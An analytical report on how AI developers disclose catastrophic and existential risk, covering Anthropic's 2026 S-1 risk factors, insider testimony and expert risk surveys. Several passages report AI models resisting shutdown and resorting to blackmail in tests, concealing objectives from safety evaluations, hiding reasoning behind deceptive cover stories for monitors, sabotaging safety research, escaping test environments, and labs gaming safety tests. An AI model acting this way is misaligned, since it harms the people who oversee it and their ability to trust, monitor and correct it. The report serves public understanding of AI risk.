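Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. In September Reuters reviewed a draft in which risk factors took up about 80 of 261 pages. The company filed publicly on 26 October, with risk factors filling 93 of 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. The risk section had grown, but its share of the document had fallen slightly, from about 31% to 28%.

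Comparing the drafts could show whether Anthropic softened any warnings between the two versions, which page counts can't. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that SEC procedures require a company to publish its confidential drafts along with the S-1 at least 15 days before it starts promoting the shares to investors in a roadshow. The October text was not final either, since the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the information "is not complete and may be changed". The cover also carries a standard notice that the SEC has not ruled on the document's accuracy or adequacy, so the filing is not an official finding about AI risk.

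SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI and went public in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risk factors. Anthropic's risk section is more than twice as long, but it also covers keeping key staff, depending on a few large customers, finding enough computing power, and local opposition to data centres, so its length doesn't show how dangerous the company considers itself. Anthropic also has an unusual ownership structure to explain, and it is fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply-chain risk".

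Anthropic's lawyers clearly did not limit the list of risks to those that management thinks likely, since it even includes sentience. *Anthropic IPO Warns Its AI Could Blackmail People* quotes the company's concern about models that "possess or could develop forms of sentience or moral status". The risk to investors is that new laws or public pressure on the models' behalf could restrict what Anthropic does with them.

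The best-known warning comes from Anthropic, which says advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if their developers and operators do not use enough safeguards and oversight. It says the risk is greater if people misuse, weaponise or copy the systems, or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges this concern exists even "within our organization". That phrase is better evidence of private concern than the warning itself because it is a statement of fact about what people at Anthropic think, although it doesn't show how many of them are concerned or how seriously.

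A second passage refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to society", which is vaguer, since a society can collapse without humanity going extinct. Anthropic promises to try to reduce these risks but adds that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

The warnings about Anthropic's own models are more specific. CBS News quotes the filing's warning that models could "resist shutdown" and even turn to "blackmail" to stay in operation. The filing's full wording is more cautious in places, referring to outputs that people could interpret as coercive and to "behavior resembling blackmail". But CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* reported in November 2025 that Anthropic's models had already resorted to blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down.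 Anthropic had disclosed those tests itself, so a lawsuit claiming that it hid them would probably fail. Still, an investor who read only the quoted sentences would think the behaviour less well established than it is.

Elsewhere, Anthropic says that its models have already become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". A model can pass a safety test because it has no harmful aim or because it hides that aim during the test, so passing becomes weaker evidence of safety as models get better at hiding. Anthropic is warning investors that the tests behind its own safety assessments may become less reliable.

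Anthropic is also frank about recursive self-improvement in the filing. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes a warning that a misaligned model could undermine this work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. An undetected flaw could then pass from one version of Claude to the next and compound. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the company adds that it might notice a sharp speed-up in its own progress only after the fact. Any plan to slow down once progress becomes too fast might therefore start late.

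Anthropic tells investors that a catastrophic AI accident might cause more harm than any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. At the end of June, the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. If an accident did $1 trillion of damage, that money and whatever insurance the company had would pay for only a fraction of it. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so most of the cost would fall on the victims, or on taxpayers if a government stepped in.

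### Is the warning extraordinary or evasive?

The risk factors astonished many journalists. Nolan called them "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company preparing to go public, and Hindustan Times ranked the prospectus among the wildest of the decade. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that "this is not an ordinary technology risk". In his view, the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

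thezvi read the same document and thought it too mild. He complains that it mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice" and treats most problems of alignment as routine. He thinks Anthropic wants to advertise a grand mission and also "sound as much as possible like a normal company". His conclusion is that it plays down the danger "quite a lot", and also its own willingness to pay for safety.

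The best-known sentences, in which AI systems "pose" risks, are in the active voice, so the complaint about the passive voice is wrong about their grammar. But it is fair about responsibility, because the systems in those sentences could belong to anybody. Anthropic does not write that Claude might cause human extinction, or that Anthropic might build the system that does. It uses "our models" when it describes blackmail, concealment and sabotaged research, which are serious but short of extinction, so readers have to connect its models to the risk of extinction themselves.

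Carpenter is also right that the filing makes alarming things sound routine. It lists the consequences of Anthropic's models developing faster than its safety measures as "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". He mocks a similar passage about flaws compounding undetected from one model to the next, where the stated result is that Anthropic's ability to deploy useful models "could be adversely affected". Some of this is due to the format, because a risk factor has to explain how an event would affect the business. But the rules would have allowed Anthropic to describe the harm to everyone else first.

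On page 186, well outside the risk section, Anthropic warns investors that misaligned systems could "cause large-scale harm through autonomous actions that are not visible or understandable" to the people using them. Lawyers have less defensive reason to put a warning there, so the passage is somewhat better evidence of what the company believes. The warning is also useful to Anthropic because the more dangerous AI is, the stronger the case for buying it from a careful developer, and the founders tell prospective shareholders that they started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

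People at Anthropic have been blunter elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Nolan reports that range as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is a narrower outcome than the one Amodei described. The State of AI quotes Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, as saying that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The passages of the filing that journalists and bloggers have reproduced contain no probability and no admission as direct as Hubinger's.

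Hubinger's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of losing everything within ten years would matter to most investors. But it is one employee's opinion, and it was public before Anthropic filed. Courts judge an omission against all the information available to investors, so leaving his estimate out was probably lawful. Still, someone who read only the prospectus would be less worried than someone who had listened to Anthropic's head of alignment science.

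The sharpest contrast is over how fast AI should advance. thezvi summarises Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Carpenter also had the impression that Anthropic considers rapid self-improvement essential. Six weeks before the filing, Amodei had named recursive self-improvement as a main reason AI was advancing too fast and developers had to slow down.

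These positions are compatible if Anthropic would slow down only alongside its rivals. According to thezvi, the company tells investors that it will admit embedded outside evaluators unilaterally but that the rest of Amodei's plan needs the whole industry to take part. Amodei made the same commitment in September, so Anthropic did not promise the public and investors different policies. The emphasis is very different, though, because Amodei told his readers that speed was the danger, while the company told prospective shareholders that its business depends on speed.

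Anthropic's later decision to delay training its next model fits thezvi's suspicion that the company is more willing to pay for safety than it wanted to tell investors. The delay may instead have come from something Anthropic learned after it filed.

When the Los Angeles Times sent questions, Anthropic declined to comment, citing the quiet period, when securities law restricts what a company selling shares may say. The rules are meant to stop companies from promoting their stock, but they also make it harder for outsiders to find out what a company's hedged statements mean.

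The press and thezvi disagree partly because they compare the filing with different things. Its warning of existential risk is remarkable for a prospectus but restrained compared with what Anthropic's own leaders say about AI. The second comparison matters more for judging whether companies understate danger, and it supports a limited version of thezvi's criticism. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe was possible and that some of its own people were worried, but it gave them much less information about how likely its experts think a catastrophe is.

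Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a parody published before the filing, imagined a company whose management considers the collapse of civilisation "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission". Anthropic explained to investors why it builds AI despite the danger, but a more demanding prospectus would also have stated how large a risk the company would refuse to take.

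### What other companies disclose

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether its risk warnings to investors are stronger or weaker than Anthropic's. It submitted a confidential draft in June 2026 and said that it had not decided when to go public, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Altman has since suggested that a listing is unlikely before 2027, according to Financial Times reporting cited in SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*.

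Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have been public companies for years, and they list risk factors in their annual reports. They face less legal pressure to disclose every risk than a company going public does. Investors who sue over an annual report usually have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, which makes these suits much harder to win than suits over a registration statement. AI is also only part of what these companies sell, so a failed model threatens their shareholders less than Anthropic's.

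AI companies' earlier warnings to investors were mild. Microsoft told investors in 2018 that AI algorithms may be flawed and that the data behind them may be biased. Alphabet's annual report for the same year referred to ethical, technological and legal challenges that could hurt its brands and demand for its products. Meta's report for 2023 had a longer list, including misinformation, deepfakes, discrimination and privacy. These are present harms, and none of the three passages mentions extinction. The passages also predate today's models, so they are poor evidence of what the three companies tell investors now.

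Warning of existential risk was not standard practice for companies building AI, so Anthropic's decision to include such a warning in its filing is somewhat informative. Other parts of the filing are closer to stock phrases. Carpenter quotes a sentence from it that begins "AI algorithms may be flawed", the same words that open Microsoft's 2018 warning.

The existential warning may also become a stock phrase. Jarvis (2026) presents it as a precedent for other AI companies going public in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Once one developer has listed the risk, lawyers for the next have to consider how omitting it would look in court. If every company copies the warning, investors will learn very little from it about what any particular company believes. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in should be more informative, because the company can't credibly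 describe the break-in as something that merely could happen.

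## What do people inside the companies say privately, or once they have left?

Jacob Coxon has made the most direct claim that AI executives sound calmer in the press than among their colleagues. He worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. If anything, he said, many executives and senior researchers tone down what they tell the press "to sound sensible", but he had heard them "express fear privately", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

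Coxon, like Hinton in 2025, was comparing what the same people say in public and in private, and he says he heard the private remarks himself. But he named nobody, and a reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that he gave no proof or specific examples. "Fear" is also compatible with what several leaders say openly. Coxon told Axios that serious leaders in the industry are "on record" as expecting the potential for human extinction, so his complaint is mostly about tone. Tone can still mislead, because passengers judge turbulence partly by how the pilot sounds. A pilot who calmly announces "a few bumps" while telling the co-pilot that he is terrified is keeping something from them.

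Coxon's descriptions of the two companies imply much hidden fear only at Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", so they would have no private fear to conceal. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

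He gave up his unvested Anthropic shares but still has equity in OpenAI. The OpenAI equity gives him a reason to exaggerate only if frightening claims make AI companies more valuable, the theory he was trying to rebut.

Other researchers had left before him, for various reasons. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* lists Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI over safety in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in 2026 warning that "the world is in peril". It also lists Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind after it signed a Pentagon deal that, in NDTV's words, permitted "killer drones". Turner has since backed Coxon's warning, but he left over what people might do with AI, so not every resignation should be counted as evidence of concern about extinction.

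### Colleagues who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In the same post, he put the chance above 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up, he said that current models pose a "low" risk and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Hubinger holds the same pair of views as Ruth, the invented assessor who rated her company's model as safe but put extinction above 10%. He stated both views publicly while working for Anthropic.

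Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale, although Hinton, Musk and Amodei had long given broadly similar warnings. Calling the post a blunder assumes that company employees normally put things more gently, which is what Coxon said. But Hubinger confirmed only that people at Anthropic hold the belief, not that his bosses hide it.

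Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic but speaking for himself, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. He said researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns*. He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026).

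Staff outside Anthropic agreed too. A hostile commentary in Zeteo listed current staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who had backed the warning, and asked what had taken them so long. Some may have feared repercussions. Zeteo quotes Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, who wondered whether his post would "get me into (more) trouble". Others may have become worried only recently, rather than hiding their doubts for years. A few hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast," according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

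Neither company contradicted Coxon directly. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company had "always been transparent" that AI would bring enormous benefits and unprecedented risks. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned about the current path of AI development. Both replies are about the companies' public statements, while Coxon's accusation was about what executives say elsewhere.

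### A director who softened his words

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government, thinks OpenAI is not on track to make AI acceptably safe. The day after Coxon's post, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI.

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) sees a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He argues that once AI can do all the work of AI research, better AI means more and better researchers, who improve the AI again. He thinks this feedback might produce more progress in algorithms in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. He also argues that developers train their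 systems to earn as much reward as they can, which could give the systems a motive to seize resources and cover their tracks. If developers build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects humans to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which implies that he expects the annual risk to grow. A constant 4% a year would add up to only about 11.5% over three years, so reaching 15% requires an average of nearly 6% a year in the second and third years. He called the figures subjective beliefs and did not claim to have a model that produces precise estimates. They seem to refer to loss of control, so they are not directly comparable with Hubinger's figure for the death of all humans.

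Readers of the statement on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argued about its tone. One commenter said Christiano was writing more softly than he would have if he were not a director, which they considered important context, and suggested that readers extrapolate to what he would otherwise have written. Another found the post stark compared with his earlier writing and thought the danger was now close enough to outweigh the pressure to be tactful. They could both be right, because if Christiano had become much more alarmed and only a little more tactful, he would still sound more alarmed than before.

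When OpenAI announced Christiano's appointment, its board chair, Bret Taylor, praised his work as "rigorous and focused on the hardest questions", according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). That praise presents Christiano as a distinguished expert but does not mention his view, stated in his own post, that there is about a one-in-seven chance of disaster by 2029.

### What staff say when nobody prints their names

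Complaints like Coxon's predate today's models. In March 2024, the company Gladstone AI published a report, commissioned by the US State Department, on the national security risks of AI. Gladstone had spoken to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. It published excerpts of what some employees had said in private, without naming them or their companies.

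One paper described an employee's worry about a "lax approach to safety" that came from the lab's desire not to slow down. Another employee feared that a lab lacked the means to contain an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most tasks, even though the lab expected to build one soon. The paper also reported that many technical staff privately thought security at their labs was too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing the models. According to TIME, an expert with direct knowledge of one lab's practices said the lab was gaming safety tests.

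These claims are more useful than an estimate of doom, because an inspector could check each of them. But the companies' names were withheld, so readers can't compare the private remarks with what those companies said publicly at the time. The total of 200 also includes experts from outside the developers, so it overstates how many insiders spoke.

The employee's fear about containment seems better founded now that OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test environment. But the employee was worried about a more powerful system and may have worked for a different company.

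Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said that many of these people expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they spoke publicly. That gives them a non-financial reason to stay silent. An engineer who is worried about safety may keep quiet because she thinks her presence makes the next model slightly safer.

The journalist Jasmine Sun has also interviewed researchers at frontier developers about jobs, speaking anonymously with both friends and strangers. She asks each one what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. In June 2026 she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that almost all of them said they had no idea. She found a "quiet consensus" that AI will displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. Sun's sample is informal, and not everyone in the industry keeps this pessimism private, since Amodei has publicly predicted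 job losses for more than a year. But some companies may still leave it out of what they tell the workers they hope to sell to.

The largest recent collection of anonymous testimony is the Axios report of 24 November 2026. Mills spoke to at least two dozen people, but some worked outside Anthropic and OpenAI, so the number of employees could be much smaller. The sources said the newest internal models were difficult or even impossible to contain in tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a deceptive "cover story" for the humans who monitor it. One researcher said models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully."

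Mills's sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and stop releasing them to the public.

In their replies, neither company disputed that the problem was serious. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and added that the company had already delayed pretraining for a recent model. Mills also noted that leaders had spoken about these risks in public, and Anthropic had told investors a month earlier that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives. If the sources are right, the unreleased models are much harder to control than a reader of those public statements would have guessed.

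### What staff say under their own names

In late July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the major developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 had signed it at launch, and the total later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support international tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

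According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Amodei's name was missing from the letter when the blogger first saw it but appeared later that day. The blogger guessed that Amodei had waited to avoid pressuring his employees, or that the organisers had kept him out of it until they published. Altman's name was still missing, but OpenAI's corporate account on X reposted the letter with what looked like an endorsement.

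The letter is poor evidence for a split between worried staff and complacent bosses, since some of the bosses signed it and a company promoted it. It is also weak evidence of how worried the signatories were. People can want a way to slow AI development without thinking a catastrophe is likely, and someone who fears cyberattacks or unemployment could sign as readily as someone who fears extinction. Support from company leaders also makes signing safer, so some signatories may have been less worried than their signatures suggest.

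Two months later Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released video interviews with current and former staff on frominside.ai. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, who still works at DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI said the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

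Palisade says it found interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 of them when the Czech technology site SMARTmania described the project. Only one of the 12 had worked at Anthropic. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. The interviews therefore show that such views exist at several companies, but not how common they are. One participant, Mary Phuong of DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

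Participants said their fears were sincere and not marketing. They also said the labs celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution, which would give a worried engineer a reason to say less at work. Irving told Reuters that it was up to him and the rest of the field "to be direct", which seems to imply that they had not always been. He said the companies' version of pacing the frontier is "don't speed up a lot", and he thinks they exaggerate how much slowing down depends on getting rivals to agree.

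### Insiders who find it funny

Some insiders laughed at the warnings. In September 2026 the BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and the replies included "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". According to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian retelling of the BBC's report, they argued that claims about extinction often rest on very hypothetical scenarios and lack concrete evidence. For example, Coxon had mentioned AI agents making and using biological weapons without explaining how they would do it. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new fear was exaggerated for the same reason.

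Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, told the BBC there was no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. He is right that nobody has shown this to be inevitable, but Hubinger and Nanda's concern doesn't depend on inevitability, because they estimate a 10% risk that humanity will not survive.

Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and then founded an AI safety company, explained some of the laughter differently. He said that people in the industry had discussed extinction for years and had not just discovered the previous week that AI might kill everybody. He thought that experts held more nuanced views than the headlines suggested, and he wanted attention for concrete problems such as users and hackers getting around a model's safeguards. Jain's remark counts against the idea of a secret fear, because his colleagues had apparently been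 talking about it all along, but it doesn't show that he thinks the risk is negligible.

The BBC's sources deserve the same caution as Palisade's. There were only a few, and people who laughed may have been more willing to reply than people who were unsure. They are still useful, because sceptical insiders are harder to find in public than worried ones. At a company whose senior researchers say that AI could kill all humans, an engineer who finds the idea silly might prefer to say so anonymously.

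Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, believes, as an outsider, that Coxon was sincere and that a "substantial group" of employees at frontier developers share his views, though perhaps not a majority. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing and worries more about AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure. He finds many employees, especially at Anthropic, out of touch and says they work with "a religious energy". He argues that because they predicted the progress of AI better than almost anyone, they now trust their own predictions too much.

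### Are the bosses more worried than their staff, or less?

Marks says that concern rises with seniority, while several of the employees who spoke to Mills say that executives no longer recognize how severe the risks are. Executives are frightened and sound calmer than they feel if Coxon and Marks are right, but are as calm as they sound if Mills's sources are right.

The accounts may conflict partly because "senior employee" is ambiguous. It could mean a researcher with ten years' experience and no say over when a product goes on sale. Hubinger, Pachocki and Clark are all senior and have all expressed worry in public, so they fit Marks's rule, but they aren't evidence of what the people who run the business think. The companies may also differ. Marks works at Anthropic, while Mills combined complaints from employees of more than one company. Coxon's own comparison suggests there would be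 more complacency at OpenAI.

The two groups may also have different dangers in mind. Suppose an executive sees a 15% chance that some future superintelligence kills everyone, and a 0.1% chance that her company's newest internal model causes a serious accident this winter. An engineer who tests that model every day puts the same two risks at 5% and 3%. So the executive is more worried than the engineer about extinction but less worried about the model. One colleague could truthfully report that she is more frightened than anyone else at the company, and another that she doesn't know what is going on in the lab.

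Employees also have to infer executives' beliefs from their actions. If a training run goes ahead despite an engineer's objection, she may conclude that her boss doesn't understand the danger, even if the boss understands it well and thinks a competitor will do the same thing next month. Coxon attributed this reasoning about competitors to Anthropic. The decision looks the same to the engineer in either case, so "out of touch" could accurately describe how executives behave but not what they think.

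Marks and the people who spoke to Mills were all giving their impressions, and neither side has produced a count. An anonymous poll of employees at every level could settle much of this if they all answered the same question about the same model and the results were reported separately for each company.

### The same people or different people?

None of these witnesses has supplied a private statement and a matching public one from the same named person. Christiano comes closest. If the commenters are right that he softened his post because he was a director, he holds back somewhat in public but still says that most people could die. Coxon and the Gladstone report relay private remarks without naming the speakers, so nobody can match them to public statements. Coxon's claim is plausible, and Kirsch's worry about getting into trouble is consistent with it, but the evidence for it is mainly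 Coxon's word.

Hubinger, Marks and the people on frominside.ai have said publicly that AI could kill everyone. Some employees therefore speak more bluntly than their companies do in official statements, and it is hard to argue that the belief itself is a secret. But the leaders and staff who signed the July letter openly agreed on one question, that the world needs a means of slowing down.

The people who spoke to Mills and the BBC mostly show that insiders disagree with one another. Some think their bosses are too relaxed, and others think their colleagues are too excitable. They would disagree even if each of them said the same things in public as in private.

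A few influential people in AI told Sun that they did not much mind whether humans stay in charge. This may be the clearest case of an opinion that people share only off the record. One of them was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be in charge. Sun did not name the speakers, and she doesn't think their view is common inside the developers.

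## How do experts rate the risks of today's and future systems?

Insiders can describe what they and their colleagues fear, but not how common those fears are. To find out, several teams have surveyed hundreds or thousands of AI experts. Their headline results seem to conflict, mostly because the teams asked different questions of different people about different systems. In one survey, half the respondents put the chance of human extinction or something comparable at 10% or more, while in another, only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry.

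### The next five years

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments, covers threats ranging from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts in late 2025. They asked the experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk to find out which threats to tackle first.

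In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. They first give ratings and reasons. The organisers then show everyone the other answers without names, and the experts can revise their own. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a famous professor's view carries no extra weight, and people can back down without embarrassment. The later rounds also clear up disagreements caused only by people reading a definition differently, but they can't correct a mistake the whole group shares.

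This team ran three rounds. For risks in their area of expertise, the experts assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the period up to late 2030. Harm counts as catastrophic if, for example, it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or destroys democracy worldwide. Suppose an expert gives the five levels 5%, 10%, 30%, 35% and 20%. Her average severity is 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.55, and her chance of catastrophe is 20%. The panel's averages for the worst risks are similar to hers.

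| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030, with no new safeguards | The same, with practical, affordable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design, whether people or the AI cause the harm) | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing one another) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (people using AI as a tool to attack) | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
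| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are so close that their ranking means little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds safeguards. They put misalignment at about 17%, or 9% with safeguards. Environmental harm and unemployment with inequality stayed above 10% even with safeguards.

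Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these numbers as if the risks were independent, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. An AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

The definition of "catastrophic" here is also broad enough to include a software failure that cost businesses $101 billion and killed nobody. Forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, in one case 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The two sets of figures differ largely because they are about different events, and the Delphi results do not measure the odds of anything close to extinction.

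The team also let each expert choose three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, but only 26.8% of the experts picked them. Power centralisation followed with 23.5%, then disinformation with 22.1%, while dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality had 21.6% each. The experts agreed much more on the danger of the next five years than on its causes. Some of the danger is political. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, another expert panel put the chance that two more of the eight largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25% if AI progress is rapid.

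AI leaders seem to give a similar answer in private. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that its journalists ask almost every AI leader they meet which AI risk worries them most, and that almost all name a deadly pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly for anyone to stop. This falls under weapons and cyberattacks, the Delphi panel's most common top concern, so the leaders are not hiding an unusual fear. They may still be hiding how strong it is, since Axios gives no probabilities from them and itself calls the scenario plausible but not likely. Developers can also admit to this fear comfortably, because it places the blame on a terrorist rather than on their own models.

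People who work on national security also worry about misuse. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed them between April and July 2026, and 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, according to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of respondents thought the risk of AI causing a catastrophe had reached or passed the limit they would accept to keep the US lead in AI. This doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because the 61% would include both someone who thinks it 2% likely but would tolerate only 1% and someone who thinks it 50% likely but would tolerate only 40%.

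### What "low" means on a developer's rating

A developer's formal risk rating for one of its own models is much narrower in scope. Anthropic reportedly raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, after a less confident assessment in August. Evan Hubinger also called the risk from present models low, despite his estimate of the chance of extinction.

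It's hard to know how much worse "low" is than "very low", because the words have no agreed numerical meaning. The risk may have grown tenfold, or just enough to move into the next category. Or the newer model may be no more dangerous than the older one, and the company may have become less sure of its tests. Anthropic gave a reason to take this last possibility seriously a month later, when it told investors that its ability to measure alignment may decline.

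A "low" risk rating for a single model can also be compatible with the Delphi panel's much more alarming figures. As an invented example, suppose that companies around the world release 100 equally risky models over five years, and that the chance of at least one causing a catastrophe is 20%. Each model then has a risk of only about 0.22%, because 1 − (1 − 0.0022)¹⁰⁰ is roughly 20%. An assessor could reasonably call 0.22% low, but the 20% risk from all 100 models would probably not reassure the people exposed to it.

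A misalignment rating also leaves out people deliberately using AI to do harm, which is most of what the experts and leaders say worries them. A company can correctly rate its model's misalignment risk as low even if the model helps a criminal write malicious software. Judging whether a developer is understating today's dangers therefore also requires looking at its assessment of misuse risk.

### Asking for a probability

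The best-known surveys about future systems come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment could mean that everyone survives but humans permanently lose control of their future, so the answers cover more than extinction.

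AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Of the 1,489 people who answered this question, half gave 10% or more, and the average answer was 18%, according to SMARTmania. A few high answers can pull the average well above the median. For example, if ten researchers answered 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 80%, the median would be 10% and the mean 18.3%, and the two highest answers would account for most of the total. Neither figure would describe a consensus, because the answers range from 0 to 80%.

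The rise in the median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 10% could mean that researchers became more worried within a year, or it could come from comparing different questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported on the previous round, from 2023, which had 2,778 respondents and is best known for its median of 5%. AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways in that round, and one version produced a median of 10%. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) quotes the team as saying that the share of respondents with estimates above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, "depending on how we asked".

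The later answers are old for such a fast-moving field. The respondents answered a year and a half before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they hadn't seen most of the models people now argue about.

### The people who didn't reply

Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for the latest survey replied. Suppose, in round numbers, that it contacted 10,000 people, 1,000 replied, and 500 of those gave a chance of 10% or more. If none of the other 9,000 would have said 10% or more, the true share among everyone contacted is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. If all of them would have, it is 9,500, or 95%. The replies alone can't rule out either figure.

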